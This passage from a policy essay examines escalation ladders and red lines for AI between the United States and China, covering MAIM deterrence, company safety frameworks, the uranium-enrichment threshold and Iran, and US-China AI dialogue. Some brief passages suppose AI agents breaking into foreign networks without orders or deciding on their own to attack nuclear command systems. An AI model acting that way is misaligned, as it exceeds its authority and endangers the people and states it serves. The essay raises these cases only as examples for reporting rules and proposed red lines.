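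The report also quotes Kahn's warning that no particular ladder should be taken as a "theory of international relations". Many people took his ladder too literally anyway. The historian Lawrence Freedman told Prospect that it was "too neat". Hersman (2020), in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, complains that even people who dismiss the "false precision" of 44 rungs tend to imagine a crisis as linear and orderly. The Russian authors likewise wrote that a nuclear confrontation could arise abruptly, without any of the lower stages of their own ladder.

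A ladder is also a poor image for accidental escalation because, as RAND points out, "you cannot fall up a ladder." RAND prefers the image of crossing a steep ravine, where the worst outcome is at the bottom and slipping is easier than climbing back.

Georgetown Security Studies Review defended the ladder by matching it to the first eight months of the war in Ukraine. It found that events had followed the ladder closely, apart from a handful of rungs that the two sides skipped or reached late. But the match depended on some generous readings, such as counting Russia's annexation of Ukrainian territory as a "declaration of limited conventional war". With 44 rungs to choose from, an analyst looking back can nearly always find one that fits, but a leader deciding what to do next needs to know which rung the enemy thinks it is on.

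### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most prominent attempt to build such a ladder for AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. It proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, no state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, because each knows its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

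The name MAIM is a play on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. A nuclear power could wait until missiles were in the air, but under MAIM a state has to act on a forecast, because it would be too late once the rival had succeeded.

The MAIM ladder starts with spying on a rival's project, then rises through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. In the worst case, a state might threaten things unrelated to AI, which would put the two sides on the older ladders that lead to general war. Hendrycks and his coauthors want governments to make these steps clear to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a low rung for a high one.

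The lowest rungs are the hardest to tell apart, because espionage and sabotage begin with the same hidden access. Covert sabotage can also fail as a warning, because a victim that doesn't detect it will think its own engineers made a mistake and learn nothing about what its rival will tolerate. Conversely, large training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, and a suspicious government might blame a rival that had done nothing.

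The difference between a cyberattack and a missile hitting a building is much clearer. It resembles one of Kahn's thresholds, and the American survey on attacks on a power plant suggested that people might treat it as one.

### When is a project threatening enough?

Governments have to put the responses in order and, harder still, decide how far a rival's project must have gone to justify each one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that MAIM depends on states watching each other's progress toward superintelligence, and that doing so reliably is harder than its authors admit. An essay from the Modern War Institute lists this difficulty among the main limits of the comparison with nuclear weapons, and casts doubt on the common assumption that great powers will recognize the critical threshold before anyone crosses it.

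*Superintelligence Strategy* is most concerned about AI systems that take over AI research completely, since a small lead might then grow very fast. But developers have been handing over that research gradually, and they sometimes learn what a model can do only months after building it. A foreign spy trying to tell when the takeover was complete would have to judge a model's abilities better than the developers who can test it directly.

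MIRI's *Refining MAIM* is sympathetic to the idea that states will act against rivals, but argues that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. It also expresses doubt that sabotage would stop a rival, and argues that the enormous stakes and the uncertainty would make each side's calculations volatile.

Suppose a government would lose 1,000 units if its rival achieved dominance, and 10 units if it sabotaged the rival's AI project, mostly through the risk of retaliation. If sabotage is sure to work, it is worthwhile whenever the project has more than a 1 percent chance of succeeding. If sabotage works only half the time, the threshold is 2 percent. In either case, sabotage would become worthwhile if an intelligence analyst raised the estimated chance of success from 0.5 to 3 percent, and no existing test of AI systems could show which estimate was right. The rival would not know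 how close it was to being attacked, because that would depend on another government's secret estimate.

Hendrycks and his coauthors answer that the threat of sabotage should give states a reason to let rivals see more, because a country that can show its data centers are serving ordinary customers is less likely to have them attacked. Inspections could then supplement spying, and AI systems might do some of the inspecting without revealing trade secrets. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) also stress that states would probably threaten any project they saw as an imminent danger to their survival, whether or not anyone had designed a system of deterrence. They think the important thing is to add measures that make this impulse less dangerous.

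The second point is persuasive as a prediction, since frightened governments may well consider sabotage. But it makes a threat more likely without clarifying what would trigger it, and a deterrent works badly if the other side cannot tell. Inspections would help more. A large data center is hard to hide, but inspectors would also need to see what its chips were running, because the same chips can be used to serve customers one week and train a new model the next. Two governments that agreed to such inspections would already have solved much of the problem that MAIM is meant to manage without an agreement.

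*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. The past few months don't clearly support this. American companies have announced a model with "critical" cyber abilities and found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, yet there is no public sign that China has sabotaged their work or threatened to. China may not have seen these projects as a bid for dominance, or it may be acting in secret. Both explanations are consistent with MAIM, which is a problem because American officials could not tell from this record how much China would tolerate.

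### Ladders of safeguards

AI companies have built a different kind of ladder, in which a developer adds precautions to its own models as they become more capable. The policy analyst Holden Karnofsky described the underlying idea in 2024 as an "if-then commitment". For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, then its developer must keep users from easily getting that help. Until a model reaches that point, the developer can keep building, and people who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still agree on how to respond to it.

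Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels in 2023, modeled on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Level 3 was for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It required stronger protection against theft of model weights and filters against dangerous requests.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two main ratings, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm much easier to follow, and needs safeguards before release. A model rated Critical could open up new routes, and needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a Critical model is roughly one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human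 help.

Models have now reached several of these thresholds, or come close enough for their developers to act as if they had.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Had the model clearly reached it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Level 3, weapons | Anthropic could not rule it out | Tighter security and narrow filters |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | High, biology | OpenAI had no definitive evidence | More safeguards at release |
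| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | High, cybersecurity | OpenAI could not rule it out | More monitoring and restricted access |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Critical, cybersecurity | OpenAI said that it had | A slower release, with the strongest cyber abilities limited to trusted testers |

In the first three cases, the companies acted without knowing whether the model had crossed the line. That is sensible for a precaution, and it is the main advantage of this kind of ladder. An unnecessary filter inconveniences some biologists and costs some money, but a state that sabotaged a data center on the same evidence might start a war.

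The fourth case is less reassuring. Critical is OpenAI's top rating, and the company's promise to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards covered cybersecurity as well as self-improvement. Two months after releasing Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which got through AISI's Zero Energy network in about a third of the time. Both models are rated Critical because there is no higher rating. A ladder with a fixed top can show that models have become dangerous, but not how much more dangerous they become after that.

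Measurement has also become harder as models have become more capable. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had passed so many of the company's automated tests of AI research that the tests could no longer rule out that it had reached the next threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could be made into a replacement for a junior researcher within three months. The employees were well placed to judge, but a Chinese official would have no reason to accept a survey of an American company's own staff.

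### Can a company's steps bind a rival state?

These commitments do not fully bind even the companies that make them. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promises to say so publicly and to remain more cautious than that developer. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and dropped a promise to pause unilaterally if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Its executives argued that stopping while others raced ahead would not make anyone safer. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

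That may be true, but a government would make the same argument about a rival country. A company that keeps its promise only while its competitors keep theirs is in the repeated game described earlier, and it needs to be able to see what those competitors are doing.

Chinese developers have at least adopted some of the vocabulary of risk thresholds. Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, was among 16 companies that promised in Seoul in May 2024 to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with yellow lines for early warnings and red lines for unacceptable dangers. But each company that signed in Seoul sets its own thresholds, so two companies could treat the same model differently and both keep their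 promise.

More fundamentally, these ladders do not match what a rival state wants, because safeguards mostly control who can use a dangerous ability. When OpenAI limits Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, criminals find it harder to misuse the model, but American defenders and perhaps American agencies can still use it. Beijing might see this less as restraint than as the United States keeping a weapon to itself. The safeguards also suit companies that keep their models on their own servers, but if a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can remove its filters.

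A limit agreed between the two countries would have to cover what each government does with the most capable models, including those it never releases. Company frameworks could still supply the tests and the shared terms for negotiating that limit.

### Do more rungs help?

The two ladders need very different things from measurement.

| | MAIM | Company safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What increases at each rung | The harm a state does to a rival's project | The protection around a developer's own model |
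| Who does the measuring | A rival, from outside and probably by spying | The developer, with full access |
| What the measurer has to establish | How close the project is to dominance, and what its owners intend | Whether the developer can rule out a dangerous ability |
| The cost of a false alarm | Sabotage, and possibly war | Delay and unnecessary restrictions |

Adding steps to the ladder makes testers more likely to disagree about which step a model has reached. Suppose two honest testers score the same model on a 100-point scale and their scores differ by 5 points. If the model is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, a single threshold has about a 5 percent chance of lying between the two scores. With ten thresholds spaced 10 points apart, the chance that one lies between them is about 50 percent.

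Disputes would be smaller but more frequent with a ladder than with a single line. If each of the ten thresholds triggers a tenth of the full response, a 50 percent chance of a dispute at one threshold puts as much of the response in dispute, on average, as a 5 percent chance of a dispute over all of it.

A ladder of many graded steps works well for a single company, which can settle a small dispute in a meeting, err on the side of caution, and remove a safeguard later if it proves unnecessary. Rivals can't settle disputes this way. Each small dispute gives one of them a chance to take a step that is not worth punishing, and the other a new reason to suspect cheating.

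Real measurements are less precise than the ones in the example. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon spanned more than three doublings, so if a treaty put a rung at every doubling, the model could have been on any of four or five rungs. At the pace METR reported in November, the best models would reach a new rung more than three times a year. RAND left arms races out of its study of escalation because states in them usually have "ample time to make deliberate decisions". But governments that needed a year to negotiate their response to each rung would fall further behind with every one.

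A long ladder of capability levels would give rivals more questions of degree to dispute. A short ladder of responses is more likely to work, provided its rungs differ in kind. Two governments might never agree on which AI project had become threatening, but both would know whether a missile had hit a data center. They could try to keep such strikes off limits even while they spied on each other's laboratories, much as American and Chinese commanders kept the Korean War from spreading across the Yalu.

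## Can governments create a line where the technology supplies none?

Governments may not need to find a natural gap in AI capability. If a limit holds because each side expects the other to stop there, as at the Yalu in the Korean War, two governments could in principle choose almost any point and make it a limit by treating it as one. In Schelling's letter game, one player's suggestion was enough to make R the usual choice.

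Uranium enrichment is a good test of this objection because it is continuous, yet governments and inspectors have treated one point on the scale as a boundary for about 70 years.

### No gap at 20 percent

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment plants remove uranium-238, usually with fast-spinning centrifuges. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, calls uranium "highly enriched" once it is 20 percent uranium-235.

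Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. For any batch,

work = product × V(product) + waste × V(waste) − feed × V(feed),

where the amounts are in kilograms, V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)), and x is the share of uranium-235 in each. Suppose a plant leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste. To make 1 kilogram of 20 percent uranium, it needs 47.9 kilograms of natural uranium and discards 46.9. The work is 0.8 + 270.9 − 233.4, or 38.3 units.

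The table applies the same formula to 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is the IAEA's benchmark for one bomb when the uranium is highly enriched.

| Enrichment | Uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 | Work to make it | Share of the work for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 3,500 kg | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 500 kg | 3,600 units | 67% |
| 20% | 125 kg | 4,790 units | 89% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 5,220 units | 97% |
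| 90% | 28 kg | 5,360 units | 100% |

In practice, a country would need somewhat more uranium than this, because each further stage leaves some uranium-235 behind, but the pattern holds. The reason is clear from a count of atoms. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 965 of the others to reach 20 percent, and then only about 27 more to reach 90 percent.

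Uranium enrichment has no natural break at 20 percent. At 19 percent, a country has done 88.8 percent of the work of reaching weapons grade, and at 21 percent, 89.8 percent. The 20 percent threshold does have some basis in weapon design, because a bare sphere of weapons-grade uranium can sustain a chain reaction at a little over 50 kilograms, while one of 20 percent uranium would have to weigh several hundred, making a bomb very impractical. But the required mass also changes gradually with enrichment, and governments could have defended a threshold of 15 or 25 percent about as well.

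### What keeps the line in place

In 1955, when the United States began agreeing to supply other countries with fuel for research reactors, it limited the fuel's enrichment to 20 percent. It later exported fuel enriched far above that limit, but in 1978 it started a program to convert reactors back to fuel below 20 percent. Manufacturers now make such fuel at 19.75 percent, which suggests that the limit still influences what they produce.

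The IAEA's rules create a jump at 20 percent enrichment, where the physics has none. Inspectors aim to detect the diversion of fresh highly enriched uranium within a month, but allow themselves a year for uranium below 20 percent. The amount that counts as significant also drops, from 75 kilograms of uranium-235 below the line to 25 above it. A plant that raises its enrichment level from 19 to 21 percent has hardly changed technically, but inspectors have to watch it much more closely.

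Countries in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under inspection, and the treaty sets no maximum enrichment level. Crossing the 20 percent line mainly makes other countries suspicious, and rivals would want a limit on dangerous AI to do more than that.

### What happened when Iran crossed it

Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent in February 2010, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Other governments protested and tightened sanctions. In 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it to mark the point where Iran would have enough of this uranium to enrich further for one weapon. Iran then kept its stock below that amount by converting some of it into a form used in reactor fuel. In an interim deal in November 2013, it agreed to stop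 enriching above 5 percent and to dilute or convert the rest.

This is fairly good evidence for constructed lines. Iran had gone up to the boundary, but the negotiators still found it a natural place to start when they wanted to move Iran back.

The second crossing went worse. The 2015 nuclear agreement capped Iranian enrichment at 3.67 percent. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and Iran passed the cap in 2019, returned to 20 percent in January 2021 and reached 60 percent that April. European governments said the January step had no credible civilian purpose, but nobody responded with force at the time. Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, almost four and a half years later, and the United States joined the attack. By then the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of 60 percent uranium, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. A wider war followed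 in 2026. That November, Trump still described an Iran without nuclear weapons as a shared interest of the United States and China, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The line gave other governments a clear warning and several years to act on it, but it did not stop Iran or settle what the response should be. The failure was political, as the measurements worked well for most of this period.

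Iran was also much weaker than the countries trying to restrain it. They could impose sanctions on it or bomb it without expecting the same in return, so the limit did not have to be self-enforcing. No stronger country can enforce a limit on the United States and China. The enrichment limit is therefore better evidence that governments can establish an arbitrary line than that two equally powerful countries can keep one.

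### A line as a bargaining chip

Iran announced most of its steps in advance and said it could reverse them if the United States lifted sanctions. It seems to have used the line as leverage, which it could do only because other governments took the line seriously.

*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026), a historian's reassessment of Thomas Schelling's work, argues that Schelling pursued two goals that often conflicted. One was a stable balance in which neither superpower had reason to strike first. The other was coercion, in which a government gets its way by raising the risk of disaster.

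Gavin's main example is a memo by Schelling that President Kennedy read in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. It advised planning for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining" if the United States used nuclear weapons. Destroying a target would matter less than the message it sent to Soviet leaders. As Gavin reads it, this meant being ready to make a demonstration strike on Soviet territory. Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, later called this approach "a mug's game". If the Americans used three weapons, he said, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until one side decided to strike first with everything.

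The memo concerned a war that the West might already be losing, so it does not refute Schelling's explanation of why limits hold, but it does make his work harder to use as a guide to peaceful coexistence. A government that helps establish a line in AI also gives itself and its rival a new way to make threats. For example, a country behind in AI could threaten to cross the line unless its rival lifted restrictions on chip exports.

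### A measure and someone to do the measuring

A constructed line would hold between rivals only if they had an agreed measure, a measurer they both trusted, repeated public use of the line, and stakes that looked about equal. Limits on uranium enrichment met the first three conditions, at least until Iran restricted inspections.

No test of AI capability is as consistent as a measurement of uranium enrichment. The closest parallel is a threshold for training compute, such as the 10^25 operations above which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A developer can estimate how much compute a model will use before training begins, but like MIRI's limits on chips, a compute threshold is only a proxy for dangerous capability.

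Chinese commentators have noticed the lack of a measure. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the US and Chinese governments first have to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behavior amount to a serious loss of control. Without that agreement, it argues, they have no basis for coordinating on anything more complicated.

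Finding an inspector whom governments trust may be even harder. An IAEA inspector can learn how enriched a sample is without learning how to build a better centrifuge. But an inspector who tested a frontier model thoroughly might also learn how to defeat it, as might one who examined the software in a nuclear command center. Neither the United States nor China would readily give the other's experts that access, and the White House has already objected to new international bodies for AI.

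Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested a more modest arrangement. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the November summit in Shenzhen, he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Each could then test its own models in a similar way, but would still have to take the other's word for the results.

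Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such requirements might be easier to agree on than a capability level, because two inspectors could agree that a company had run a required test even if they disagreed about what the score meant.

### What Washington and Beijing have built so far

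A line gains strength when people keep using it in public, and the American and Chinese governments have barely started. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that they agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials told him that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible reason for the United States to attend, but it also gives Chinese officials reason to say as little as possible.

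Teams from the two countries discussed AI again in September, shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. During the visit, the governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

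The U.S. and Chinese governments describe their dialogue slightly differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government as announcing an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence. China's announcement did not use the term. The difference is harmless in an agreement that only commits the two sides to talk.

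It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. When a reporter asked for the date on October 8, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Bessent said on November 10 that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on November 19, but the Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) mentions no separate session. Five days later, Caixin's caption to Abiri's article still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. Neither government appears to have announced a session by December 5, although the two sides may have met privately or counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

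According to BigGo Finance, Trump told NBC after the summit that he and Xi favored at least minimal guardrails but had not gone into what "minimal" meant. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The dialogue and channel include no verification or enforcement, so Lonergan describes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that give rivals a clearer view of each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. They do not limit what either country can build. Berkowitz points out that it is also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

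The channel might still help create a line over time. Suppose each government reported every case in which an AI agent from its country broke into a foreign network without orders. After 20 reports, each side would have a fairly good idea of which cases the other considered serious, even if they had never agreed on a definition. Yuyuan Tantian similarly argues that without notifications, the two countries will have no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. It wants rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report them. Setting consequences for failing to report would turn a confidence-building measure into something closer to arms control.

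### Proposals from unofficial talks

Experts outside government have been more specific. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In September 2026, two participants published recommendations, which AsiaOne described in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

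Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also proposed protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same phrase for different amounts of machine autonomy.

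Jiang's definition may be the most useful of these ideas because it addresses a disagreement the official statements left open. But a definition would not let either country see who had authorized an attack.

He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive system might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and another country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Officials could call to explain that the first operation was an accident, or that they were still investigating it.

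Existing hotlines have a discouraging record. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls after a suspected Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days or longer. An automated exchange could be over in minutes. Neither government has publicly endorsed the experts' proposals.

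### Who would give up more?

The requirement that the stakes look equal is probably the hardest to meet, because under a limit, the leading country and the one behind it give up different things at different times.

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and would reach an agreed line in three months. It stops there, while China keeps working until month nine, when it reaches the same line and stops too. For those six months only the United States has held back, and by the end it has lost its lead. If both countries instead froze their AI at its current level, the United States would keep its lead and China would have to accept being behind indefinitely. Each country therefore has a reason to refuse the agreement the other would prefer.

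In the repeated game, each side originally got 1 when both went ahead and 3 when both held back. A leader that expected to win an unrestricted race might value it at 2.8 instead of 1. Even if its rival were certain to catch any breach, the discount factor needed to sustain restraint would then rise from 0.5 to 2/(2 + 0.2), or about 0.91. If the leader valued the race at 3 or more, patience alone would not make it hold back.

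American policy in 2026 fits this pattern. At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead, AsiaOne reported. Three days before that summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. China argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. Chinese officials already facing limits on chips might well see a limit on AI capability as another way to keep China behind.

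A leading country has a strong incentive to refuse a limit, but it might accept one if it expected to lose its lead anyway or feared its own AI more than its rival's. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit strategic arms in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up in missile numbers. This suggests that countries may find it easier to agree on an AI limit as the gap between them narrows, though by then both may be well past the level they would have wanted to avoid.

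A limit between the United States and China, the two leaders in AI, could also cause problems elsewhere. Gavin warns that stability between great powers can conflict with efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If the two countries stopped at some level of AI, developers in other countries could keep working until they caught up, and both governments would want to know what would happen then.

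### How would a limit end?

The enrichment cap in the 2015 Iran deal was due to expire after 15 years, and critics complained from the start that Iran could wait. Any expiry date also weakens the incentive to comply before it arrives. In the repeated game, neither side has a reason to hold back in a known last round, because there is no later round in which to punish a breach. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to hold back in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real governments rarely reason that far ahead, but they would probably start preparing well before the date.

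The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and set off more than 50 explosions in about two months, including the largest in history, so it must have been preparing during the pause. A country that kept its chips and its plans for the next model ready during an AI pause could also move quickly once the pause ended.

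Governments could tie the end of a limit to a condition, such as both sides being able to verify certain safeguards, instead of a date. But then either side could claim that the condition had been met.

Restraint that a rival can see may help to establish a new limit. In June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Less than two months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning them. The three countries had already planned the treaty talks, so the announcement may have made little difference. However, Soviet scientists could check Kennedy's promise by sampling the air. If Washington had announced its companies' pause in cryptography research this October, Beijing would have had no comparable way to check that the companies had stopped.
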